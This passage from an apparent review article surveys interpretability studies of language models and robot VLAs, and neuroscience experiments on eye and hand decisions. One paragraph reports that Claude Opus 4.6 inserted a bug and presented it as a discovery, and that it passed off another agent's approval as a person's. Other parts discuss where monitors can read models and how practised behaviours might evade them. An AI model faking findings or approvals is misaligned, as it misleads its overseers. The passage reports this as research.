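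In one example, a model is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. At the word for "small", a group of early features responds to the idea of size. At the last token, in the middle layers, another group responds to the request for an opposite. These antonym features influence which tokens the attention heads attend to, and features that favour saying "large" become active. Features in the first few layers detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark. In the late layers, the information about meaning and language combines, and language-specific features favour "big", "grand" or 大.

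The step from "small" to "large" is the least certain because it runs through attention, which the method treats as fixed and so can't explain.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced each ingredient separately:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- **Operand.** They replaced the size features with heat features, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
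- **Output language.** They replaced the features that register the language, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

In the first two replacements, features found in one channel changed the output in two others. This kind of evidence is scarce for tools. But replacing the operation took effect only at about four times the features' normal strength, and the researchers used six times, so the model was probably in a state that it never reaches by itself.

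The three circuits also differ more than their simplified diagrams show. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three circuits after the researchers removed minor contributions. The features for saying "large" act more directly on the English word, whereas French and Chinese depend more on extra features that favour words in a particular language.

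To see how general the sharing is, they took paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations and compared the sets of active features, $A$ and $B$, for each pair of languages:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Features overlapped most between languages in the middle layers, while those in the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. A monitor meant to work across languages should therefore read the middle layers, and it may work less well in small models.

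Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The antonym circuit shows that a model can combine a shared idea with a separate choice of language, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

### A code that many tasks can read

If a network stores an idea in a common format, it should be able to use that idea in tasks other than translation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many specialised parts of the brain can access it. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

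They look for hidden states that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later. A small change in the hidden state $h_\ell$ at position $t$ changes the final hidden state at that position and at every later position $t'$. They average the size and direction of this effect over positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\quad\text{for }t'\ge t$$

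Combining $J_\ell$ with the output weights $u_v$ gives each token $v$ its own direction at layer $\ell$:

$$j_v=J_\ell^\top u_v$$

A large projection $j_v\cdot h_\ell$ means that the state $h_\ell$ would, on average, make the model more likely to write $v$ at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call this readout the Jacobian lens. They define the J-space as the set of states that are positively weighted sums of a few directions $j_v$, usually no more than 25.

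If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, $j_v$ would be the output direction that Wu and colleagues compared with their tool vectors. The lens adjusts that direction for the average effect of the later layers. It could therefore help test whether the middle layers prepare a tool's name along a different direction that later layers convert into the output direction, which Wu and colleagues' experiments left open. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version of the lens that counts only the effect on the current token ($t'=t$), which would be a stricter control for tool steering than the output weights alone.

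To exchange one idea for another, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, work out how much of each the hidden state contains, and swap the two amounts:

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h\leftarrow h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers in $c$. The rest of the hidden state does not change.

The clearest test of whether different tasks share the same idea is to apply one swap to several questions. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent as if the prompt had named China. They tested swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The intended answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

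The swap failed about half the time, even at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated where the lens had barely detected the original idea. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere or store them along directions that don't match any single token.

The swap also works on ideas that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the Chinese version of the antonym question, replacing the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This supports Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude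 models share ideas across languages but favour English.

To test whether directions outside the J-space work just as well, the researchers also built a representation of each unspoken idea without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside, typically 10% to 15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. The part outside changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the idea from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

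### What the shared code leaves out

A successful swap shows that later steps can read an idea from the J-space, but it doesn't show that every use of the idea depends on the J-space. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by various questions and instructions. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens.

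| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

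Across eight passages, the lens detected the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks. The swap changed nearly every answer about the language but had little effect on the continuation or the detection of the French sentence. A monitor could therefore read the same signal before each of these outputs, even though only some of them depend on it.

The continuation may have had an advantage, because the researchers changed only the question and the model could still look back at the Spanish passage. In a second experiment, they removed this possible advantage by making the change at every token. The model saw text with lines of a fixed width and either continued it or reported the number of characters in a line. Altering the count moved the reported number from 46 to 65, but the model still broke the lines in the same place when it continued the text. The lens detected almost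 no numbers while the model was continuing the text.

Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that don't need the J-space as automatic. An agent's tool call might become as automatic as a line break if training has reinforced it thousands of times, and the researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour could also bypass the J-space.

It is hard to predict which tasks are automatic and which are flexible. To find out which abilities need the J-space, the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, to near zero at the widest range, but almost no change appeared on multiple-choice questions and judgements of sentiment. Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve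 the J-space. However, the same removal brought Sonnet 4.5 well below Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test in which the model has to produce the answer itself.

The lens can find only directions tied to single tokens, so it splits "prompt injection" into two words and may miss a plan that has no short name. It also doesn't show how ideas fit together. If "email" and "delete" both appear, the model might be about to delete an email or to send one about a deleted file. Gurnee and colleagues decided partly after seeing the results where the shared workspace ends and the final layers that prepare the next word begin, and they say they lack a principled definition of the difference.

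Anthropic researchers did this work on the company's own models. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their views in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the work, were among them. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), explains that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it isn't a replication. Gurnee and colleagues have released code and a version of the lens for open models, so other groups can try the swaps without access to Claude.

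### From a shared idea to a shared choice

The translation and antonym experiments gave the model little to decide, because the prompt fixed the concept, the operation and the language, leaving a competent model one sensible answer. An agent could represent "refund" the same way when it writes to a customer and when it calls a payment tool, yet promise the refund and never make the payment. A similar mismatch appeared in the comparison of chat with tool use, where models recognised harm in much the same way in both but refused at very different rates.

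One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to testing a choice. They showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, then answer with one letter. Before the answer, the lens detected words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, although both prompts mentioned both strategies. Swapping the directions for these two sets of words reversed the choice in both cases.

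The researchers changed something here that concerns what the model will do, rather than its topic. But they report this for only one pair of prompts, and the reported mood nearly determines the answer. The model also had only one way to respond.

The lens has detected related signals in agents that use tools. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens detected "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another test, the model had a second agent approve an action and presented this as a person's approval, and the lens detected "fake" again. The same word in two different actions hints at a shared representation of deception. However, these are selected transcripts, and the researchers did not swap or remove the "fake" signal in either case to see whether the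 action changed.

The repeat-or-switch task could be extended to test whether different outputs depend on the same decision. The model would report its choice as a letter, as a French word or as a call to one of two tools, with the same history in each case. The experimenter would choose the directions and strength of the swap using only the letter version. If the swap also reversed the French answer and the tool call, all three outputs would depend on the same variable. If it reversed the letter but not the tool call, the call would depend on a separate computation, much as the model kept writing Spanish after a swap made it name the language as French.

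## Networks built with separate action modules

A language-model agent produces all its outputs with the same weights, so an experimenter cannot hold the tool fixed and change only the decision. Some networks that control simulated bodies and robots have separate weights for producing actions. An experimenter can change the state on one side of the boundary between these weights and the rest of the network, and observe the effect on the other.

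### One branch for each joint

Tavakoli and colleagues tested their branching network, in which a common trunk feeds one branch per joint, on several bodies. The largest was a humanoid with 17 joints and 33 settings per joint, which makes about $6.5\times10^{25}$ combined actions, but the network needs only $17\times33=561$ outputs. It controlled the humanoid much better than DDPG, a standard method for continuous movement, although DDPG did as well or better on the simpler bodies.

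They attribute the benefit of a common trunk to the rich features it learns from the training signals of all the branches. This explanation is about how well the trunk describes the situation, and it would hold even if the branches made every choice. Their comparison with separate networks for each joint doesn't isolate the trunk's effect, because those networks also lacked a common estimate of how good the situation was.

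The training target can help to coordinate the joints too. After each step, training moves every branch's score towards the same number:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\frac1N\sum_{d=1}^{N}Q_d^-\big(s',\,\text{best setting of joint }d\text{ in }s'\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts future rewards, $s'$ is the next situation and $Q^-$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. Because the target averages over all $N$ joints, each branch learns from how well the whole body is doing.

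Good coordination doesn't imply a decision in the trunk. Suppose two joints have to swing to the same side to get past an obstacle, and the reward is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. If one joint goes left with probability $p$, the other's expected reward is $p$ for going left and $1-p$ for going right, so at $p=\tfrac12$ both choices are equally good. A variable in the trunk that means "left" would send both joints the same way, and it would be a shared decision. But the joints would agree just as often if each branch had independently learned to go left at every obstacle. Tavakoli and colleagues compared learning curves, which look the same in both cases.

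In *Online Frequency Scheduling by Learning Parallel Actions*, Giovanidis, Leconte and colleagues (2024) used this design to assign mobile-phone users to radio frequency bands, with one branch per band. They give the trunk a more modest name, "shared representation", and place the decisions in the branches, which learn "correlated but local decision policies". They also propose a version in which a single sub-network serves every band and receives a label for the band it is working on. This version has no band-specific weights, much as a language model has no tool-specific weights, and the label plays the same role as a tool's description in a prompt.

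### When many tasks produce a common code

A layer called a "decision module" may hold only features, so it matters what kind of features it learns. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) gives some indication from small networks. The inputs were scrambled versions of a few underlying variables, and the networks were trained on one or more classification tasks. Networks trained on one task learned little beyond that task's answer. With roughly as many tasks as underlying variables, the hidden layer represented each variable in much the same way regardless of the others' values, so a classifier trained on part of the range also worked on the rest.

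A simplified calculation shows why the number of tasks should matter. Let $z$ hold the $D$ underlying variables, and suppose that each of $P$ outputs has to report a weighted sum of them. If the outputs read the hidden state $h$ through weights $W$, then

$$Wh=Mz$$

where row $i$ of $M$ gives the weights for task $i$. When the tasks are varied enough for $M$ to have rank $D$, which requires $P\ge D$, one can solve for the variables: $z=M^{+}Wh$, where $M^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Every variable is then a fixed linear function of the hidden state. With fewer tasks, some combination of variables affects no output, and nothing forces the network to keep it in a readable form. Real sorting tasks fix only the sign of each sum, so the argument is approximate. It also assumes that the outputs read the common layer directly. Each of Tavakoli and colleagues' branches has a hidden layer of its own,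 which could untangle a much messier code.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) describes training recurrent networks, which carry their state forward in time, on fifteen tasks modelled on animal experiments. The networks reused the same pattern of activity for tasks with a common component. For instance, all the tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring-shaped set of states to store it. Disabling a cluster of units that implemented one component reduced performance much more on the tasks that needed it than on the others.

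Both results are evidence that networks reuse variables and procedures, but not that they reuse a finished choice. The ring of remembered directions comes closest to a finished choice, because in some tasks the network will respond in the remembered direction. However, those networks had only one way of responding, so the experiments couldn't show whether a second kind of output would use the same ring.

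### Robots with a language backbone

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its backbone is a network already trained on images and text. In some designs the backbone outputs the movements as special tokens, while in others it passes information to a motor module with its own weights, often called an action expert. The expert in $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely studied VLA, has 18 layers and produces fifty movements at a time by refining random noise in ten steps. Every layer of the expert takes information from the backbone, so the backbone doesn't pass on a finished decision at any single point.

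Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied token-writing models. They looked for neurons whose output weights favour words such as "slow" or "up" and held these neurons at a fixed value while the model controlled a robot. These models no longer write words, so an effect on the robot's movement would mean that a concept learned for text is still used to control movement.

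In simulation, steering OpenVLA with "fast" neurons led to movements 28% larger on average than steering it with "slow" neurons. On a real arm, with $\pi_0$-FAST, the "low" neurons gave the lowest path and the "slow" neurons the smallest steps, while "high" and "fast" made little difference. The speed result on the real arm is weaker evidence because the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, and the researchers measured what the steered model would have done from the same positions. Steering "up" in the early layers alone had almost no effect (a displacement of 0.007, against 0.086 in the late layers), so the neurons that moved the arm may sit close to the step that produces the movement tokens.

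### Steering the backbone and watching the arm

When a separate action module produces the movement, a change in the backbone has to pass through that module's weights before it reaches the arm. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the backbones of four such models, but not on their action modules. The probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the arm's position. Most of these models receive that position as an input, so being able to read it from the backbone is not evidence of a plan. The coming movement was harder to read, especially in data from real robots.

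They then used probes to steer $\pi_{0.5}$. If a probe's reading $\hat\xi=W\cdot x+b$ is below the lowest acceptable value $\xi_{\min}$, the smallest push that corrects it is

$$u=(\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

and they add $u$ to the hidden state at every token. The push is zero when the reading is already acceptable, which avoids the very large disturbances common in steering experiments. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice, in 100 simulated runs for the wine bottle and 50 runs on a real arm for each of the others. "Neuron steering" is the method of Häon and colleagues.

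| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Neuron steering | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle, held at the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug of coffee, held by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not a fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The robot picked up the mug in every run and always handled the object it had chosen, so steering changed the choice without disrupting the movement. This is the best evidence that a backbone can hold something like a decision that a separate motor module carries out. The experiment had no control with random perturbations of the same size, but neuron steering made results worse for the wine bottle, which suggests that not every perturbation works.

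Another of their tests bears on whether the action expert makes such choices by itself. They wanted the arm to carry an object either below 10 centimetres or above 20. Instead of steering, they ran the expert from up to 100 different noise samples at each step and picked the movement that came closest to the required height. The arm kept within the limit in fewer than 10% of runs, so the height doesn't depend much on the noise the expert starts from. It could still depend on the expert's weights, which are the same for every sample.

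It is unclear whether the probes found anything general, since each was specific to one choice. The blender and oven tasks offered an obvious transfer test. A direction for "the safe object" fitted on the fork and the banana should also pick the glass bowl over the plastic one if it encodes safety, but not if it encodes reaching for a banana.

### Giving the robot a goal without an instruction

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, intervened on both sides of the boundary in five VLAs. (This is a different Grant from the one who studied unnatural hidden states.) They first checked how much the models use the instruction. Giving $\pi_{0.5}$ an empty instruction cut its success rate from 91% to 32% in a task set where the scene mostly reveals the goal, and from 93% to 6% in a set where one scene allows several goals.

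The models also encode information about the instruction that they don't act on. A probe could distinguish the types of instruction, including negated ones, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when $\pi_{0.5}$ was instructed *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. A monitor could therefore correctly detect that the robot had been told not to do something and still be wrong about what the robot would do.

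Grant and colleagues tested whether the backbone can supply a goal. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the hidden states of the filler tokens at a single layer. One edit added the average difference between the states for the true instruction and those for the filler, using a separate average for each position. A simpler edit added the same direction at every position. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

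| Edit to the backbone | $\pi_{0.5}$ | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (filler only) | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| None (true instruction) | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Difference at each position | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| One direction at all positions | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
| Random direction | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
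| Edit for a different task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

In four of the five models, editing the backbone restored a goal that was no longer in the instruction. It did not in OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, text and movements in one stack of layers. The form of the signal differs among the other four. A single direction is enough in $\pi_{0.5}$ but does not work in SmolVLA, where each token position needs its own change.

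The edit may restore the instruction rather than a decision. In $\pi_{0.5}$ it worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at layers 9 and 13, presumably because information from the instruction's tokens had by then already passed to other parts of the network. At layer 2 the network has hardly begun to relate the words to the scene, so restoring the meaning of "place the bowl on the stove" there is not very different from typing it. Grant and colleagues also point out that the edit did not have to override a competing instruction and that it came from runs in the same scene.

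### Can the motor module override the backbone?

One experiment suggests that an agent's decision can be read before it reaches a particular tool. Researchers recorded the hidden states of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert during task A and wrote them over the expert's states while the robot faced the scene and instruction of task B. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements resembled those of task A more than those of task B 99.6% of the time, and it completed task B in only 2.6% of runs. A real robot arm performed the recorded task in all 26 runs for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the pair reversed. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 runs.

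Grant and colleagues conclude that the expert stores movements as fixed programs tied to positions in the workspace. Their experiment can't show that, because they overwrote the expert's last two layers. Only the output step comes after those layers, and no information about the new scene can enter there. Apart from the effect of the noise that the expert starts from, the network has to repeat the movements of the recorded run, regardless of where the object is now or how the expert stores movements. Without the overwriting, the arm did reach for the moved object, which is hard to reconcile with a program that ignores the scene.

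Their random-direction control gave only chance-level resemblance to task A, which rules out general disruption as the cause but not replay. A benchmark they cite gives better support for the idea of fixed programs. In it, small shifts in the objects' positions cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate to at most 38% and that of two other VLAs to zero. This shows the models are brittle, but not which part of them is responsible.

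SmolVLA gives a more informative comparison because the researchers could overwrite only what the feed-forward parts add, so information about task B could still get through. Movements resembled task A 78.6% of the time after a change to the expert and 25.6% after a change to the backbone (50% would mean no preference). Changes to the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while changes to the backbone mostly left it stalled until time ran out. This shows that a disturbed motor module can pull the robot away from the goal in the backbone, though no one has yet observed an undisturbed module doing so.

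A smaller experiment tested whether the dimensions that reveal the task in the expert also control it. The last layer of $\pi_{0.5}$'s expert has 1,024 dimensions, from which a classifier could tell four tasks apart with 72% accuracy. The researchers copied only the 20 dimensions most useful for this from one task's run into another's. The robot continued its original task in every run for three of the five pairs of tasks and in 67% of runs for a fourth, whereas copying all 1,024 dimensions made it fail completely on four of the five pairs. A monitor on those 20 dimensions would often identify the task correctly, but they don't control it. The early backbone looks like the better place to monitor this model, although a reading there shows only what the instruction is, not whether the arm will follow it.

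So far, little research has examined how the motor modules handle a changed instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) claims to be the first systematic study of where in the action-decoding components this happens.

### One code for different bodies

None of these steering experiments transferred a direction from one robot body to another. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes separately for each model and dataset, and Grant and colleagues derived their edits within each model. Their closest analysis to a comparison between action modules covers OpenVLA, which writes movements as tokens, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version retrained to output them as continuous numbers. Given the same images, the two models' average hidden states had cosines above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Retraining evidently changed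 the first half of the network very little. But some similarity is expected because OpenVLA-OFT began as a copy of OpenVLA, and averages can match closely even if the differences between one situation and another do not.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Actions*, built a common code into the design. Their October paper trains $\pi_{0.5}$ to predict what they call an Effect instead of the robot's commands. To construct the Effects for training, a separate network combines three records from a demonstration: the commands, the robot's actual motion and the visible changes in the scene. The result is a list of 256 numbers for each of the next 30 time steps. When the robot is in use, the VLA predicts the Effect $\hat E$ from the current images, instruction and robot state, and a decoder turns it into commands:

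$$\hat A^{e}=D^{e}(\hat E,\,s^{e})$$

Here $s$ is the robot's current state and $e$ is its body, which has either one arm or two in this study. Each body has its own adapters to read and write its commands, but both use the same network to predict the Effect.

On eleven simulated tasks, the method succeeded in 51% of runs, compared with 39% for the released version of $\pi_{0.5}$. The whole gain came from two-armed tasks. The table also includes results from when Lin and colleagues built the Effects from fewer records.

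| What the network learned to predict | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Commands ($\pi_{0.5}$) | 63.7% | 9.7% |
| Effect built from commands only | 57.2% | 30.9% |
| Effect built from commands and visible changes | 48.7% | 25.5% |
| Effect built from commands and the robot's motion | 55.7% | 21.6% |
| Effect built from all three | 62.3% | 37.3% |

An Effect built from commands alone contains no record of what the commands achieved, yet it accounts for about 21 of the 28 points gained with two arms. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from representing consequences. The study trained only one network per method, so the improvement could come from the common format or from other differences in training. Adding just one of the other two records made results worse on average, and only adding both helped. Precision also suffered on some tasks. For example, success at picking up an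 object with tongs fell from 43% to 5%.

One-armed and two-armed tasks share a 256-dimensional format, but they could still occupy different parts of it, as email and payment did in the toy network with separate axes, with each decoder reading only its own part. Lin and colleagues write that the design doesn't require different robots to produce the same Effect for the same outcome, and that shared parameters don't establish a representation independent of the body. One could test whether the code is shared by giving the Effect predicted for a one-armed task to the two-armed decoder. If one of the two arms then performed the task, the code would have the same meaning for both bodies.

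Even then, the decoder would influence what the robot does, because it also receives the robot's current state. When Lin and colleagues skipped the prediction and gave the decoder Effects computed from 110 demonstrations, ten for each task, the robot succeeded in only 25 of the 110 runs, including 5 of the 50 on two-armed tasks.

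## Decisions by eye and by hand in monkeys and people

Neuroscientists were studying a version of this question in animals well before language-model agents existed. A monkey can choose one of two lights by looking at it or by reaching for it, and different areas of its cortex prepare the two movements. The brain might choose a light first and then send that choice to the circuits that move the eye or the hand, or the circuits for each movement might make the choice themselves. We couldn't infer how artificial networks work from the answer for monkeys, but the experiments show what evidence is needed to distinguish a shared decision from one tied to a single output.

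### Two theories and two designs

*A Biologically Plausible Computational Theory for Value Integration and Action Selection* (Christopoulos, Bonaiuto and Andersen, 2015) describes two theories. In the goods-based theory, the brain gives each option a value, compares the values without regard to movement, and only then plans how to move. In the action-based theory, the brain partly prepares several movements at once, and these plans compete until one wins.

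Some recordings they cite fit the second theory. When a monkey can either look at a target or reach for it, two areas towards the back of the brain become active together. These are the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which specialises in planning eye movements, and the parietal reach region. After the monkey settles on one movement, activity rises in the matching area and falls in the other.

Their own computer model has one network for eye movements and a competing one for reaches. But it stores the expected reward at each place in a form that doesn't depend on the effector, the body part that will move. An action-based account can therefore include a shared value signal. The theories all allow for some sharing but differ on where the brain compares the options.

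Experimenters test this in two standard ways. In one, the animal makes the same kind of choice with its eyes in some trials and its hand in others, and the experimenter silences a brain area to see which choices change. In the other, called delayed response mapping, the subject makes a judgement before learning which movement will report it. Brain activity that differs between the two possible judgements at that stage can't be a plan for the movement.

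In most experiments of the second kind, the subject already knows whether to respond with the eyes or the hand and has to choose only the direction of the movement. These experiments test whether a decision exists upstream of a particular movement, which is a weaker claim than saying that the eyes and hand share that decision.

### Silencing the eye area and the reach area

Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, used an injected drug to temporarily silence neurons in LIP on one side of the brain in two monkeys. LIP on each side mainly represents the opposite half of the visual field, so if it contributes to a choice, silencing it should make the monkey pick targets on the opposite side less often.

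Two targets flashed up, one on the left and one on the right, and choosing either earned the monkey the same reward. After a delay of one to two and a half seconds, the monkey either looked at where one target had been or moved a cursor there with a joystick. During joystick trials it had to keep its eyes on the centre of the screen. Other trials showed a single target, so the monkey had no choice to make.

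The same laboratory had already silenced the reach region in two monkeys doing a similar task, in *Inactivation of Parietal Reach Region Affects Reaching But Not Saccade Choices* (2015). Saccades are rapid eye movements. A third experiment, *Motor role of parietal cortex in a monkey model of hemispatial neglect* (2015) by Kubanek and colleagues, silenced both areas, but its monkeys had to report which of two targets had appeared first. The table shows how silencing affected choices of the target on the side opposite the silenced area.

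| Area silenced and task | Choices by eye | Choices by hand |
|---|---|---|
| LIP, free choice | down 23% to 36% | down 11% to 12% |
| Reach region, free choice | no change | strongly down |
| LIP, which came first | shifted | no change |
| Reach region, which came first | no change | shifted |

Because of the single-target trials, these results are evidence about choosing and not just about moving. If another area made the choice and sent LIP the result, LIP would receive one target, much as it does when only one target appears. The monkeys in the 2018 experiment still made single-target eye movements accurately, so they should also have accurately carried out a choice made elsewhere. Their choices by eye shifted anyway, so the choice was probably not yet final when LIP took part in it. This reasoning doesn't exclude the possibility that LIP influences the choice by sending signals back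 to another area.

The difference between eye and hand in the 2018 experiment is less certain than the percentages suggest. It barely reached statistical significance in each animal ($p=0.04$ and $p=0.035$), and one monkey had only four sessions with the drug. In the other monkey, the drug also disturbed reaching itself: success on single-target reaches fell from 81% to 73% on the side opposite the injection and from 77% to 55% on the same side. Christopoulos and colleagues counted only correctly completed trials as choices. If free-choice reaches failed in the same pattern, more same-side reaches were left out of the count, which would have hidden part of the shift in hand choices. The monkey with only four drug sessions didn't have this problem and showed the same difference.

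The researchers also considered whether the joystick task was harder, since the monkey had to look at one place while reaching for another. Extra difficulty should have made hand choices more vulnerable to the drug, but they were less vulnerable.

It is harder to explain why hand choices shifted at all, given that Kubanek and colleagues found no such shift. LIP might direct attention to one side of space whichever movement is used. Attention alone would shift eye and hand choices equally, but it could account for the smaller part of the shift that is common to both, and Christopoulos and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The eye and reach areas also influence each other. In *Spatial and temporal eye-hand coordination relies on the parietal reach region*, silencing part of the reach region shortened reaches but not eye movements when each was made alone, and affected both when they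 were made together. The experiments also differed in several other ways, including whether the monkeys moved a joystick or reached naturally, and whether they responded to remembered targets or immediately.

### A judgement made before the movement is known

Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019) used delayed response mapping to study the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare arm movements (*Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity only when ...*). Two monkeys had to judge which of two colours was more common in a checkerboard and reach for the target of that colour. The targets always appeared in the same two places, but their colours swapped at random between trials. In one version of the task the coloured targets came first, and in the other the checkerboard did.

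For a red and green checkerboard, let $c$ be $+1$ if red is more common and $-1$ if green is. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the red target is on the right and $-1$ if it is on the left. The correct reach is then

$$r=c\,m$$

with $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left. Because $m$ is random, a neuron that responds only to $r$ carries no information about the colour. The experimenters could therefore separate the judgement from the reach, and in the checkerboard-first version they could look for $c$ at a time when $r$ did not yet exist.

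The recordings from the checkerboard-first task covered 499 units, mostly single neurons, in one monkey and 104 in the other. Almost none responded differently to the two colours while the monkey looked at the checkerboard. In the second monkey, half of the neurons responded when the checkerboard appeared, but in the same way to either colour. Once the coloured targets also appeared, many neurons in both monkeys signalled the direction of the coming reach.

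The failure to find a colour signal is informative only if the monkey had judged the colour by then, and the first monkey may not have. To perform equally well, it needed a much larger imbalance between the colours when the checkerboard came first (42%, against 10% when the targets did), and it responded more slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have remembered the checkerboard and put off most of the judgement. The second monkey was just as accurate in both versions, and it responded to the hardest checkerboards about 230 milliseconds sooner when they came first. It had evidently used the waiting time to judge the colour, so its neurons provide the stronger evidence.

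The neurons' timing also suggests that the colour had already been processed somewhere else. In the second monkey, information about reach direction emerged 134 milliseconds after the last cue when the checkerboard came first, and 193 milliseconds after it when the targets came first. Wang and colleagues name the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex as a leading candidate for the missing colour signal, but they did not record there.

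They compare their result with an earlier experiment by Gold and Shadlen on the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements. Gold and Shadlen electrically triggered eye movements while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The triggered movements revealed a developing command to move the eyes when the monkey knew where the targets were, but not when coloured targets appeared in random places after the dots had gone.

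### Why a signal can depend on the hand but not on the button

*Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (Esmeyer, Schmidt and Blankenburg, 2025) distinguishes two levels of movement. The effector is the body part, here the right hand, and the motor action is the specific movement, here a press of the left or right button. A signal could depend on the effector but not the motor action if it exists because the hand is going to answer but doesn't specify which button the hand will press.

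Esmeyer, Schmidt and Blankenburg scanned people as they decided whether one flickering light had a higher or lower frequency than another. A cue at the start told participants which light to compare with which, so "higher" did not always mean that the frequency had gone up. After a two-second decision phase, a triangle pointed up for "higher" or down for "lower", and participants judged whether it matched their decision. Two coloured discs then showed which button meant a match and which a mismatch. During the decision phase, participants knew which hand they would use but could not know which button.

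In 24 participants, a classifier could distinguish "higher" from "lower" using activity patterns in several regions, including the left dorsal premotor cortex and the left intraparietal sulcus, a fold that contains the human counterpart of LIP. So the decision could be read in areas associated with movement, although it didn't correspond to any particular movement.

Everyone in this experiment answered with the same hand, so its results alone can't show that the signal depends on the hand. The evidence for that comes from comparing them with an earlier experiment on vibrations felt through the skin, in which people answered with their eyes. In that experiment, the classifier succeeded in the frontal eye field but not in the dorsal premotor cortex. The comparison is suggestive, but the two experiments used different groups of people and tested different senses. A signal for the right hand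 should also be stronger in the left half of the brain, which controls that hand, but Esmeyer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sides when they compared the peak locations.

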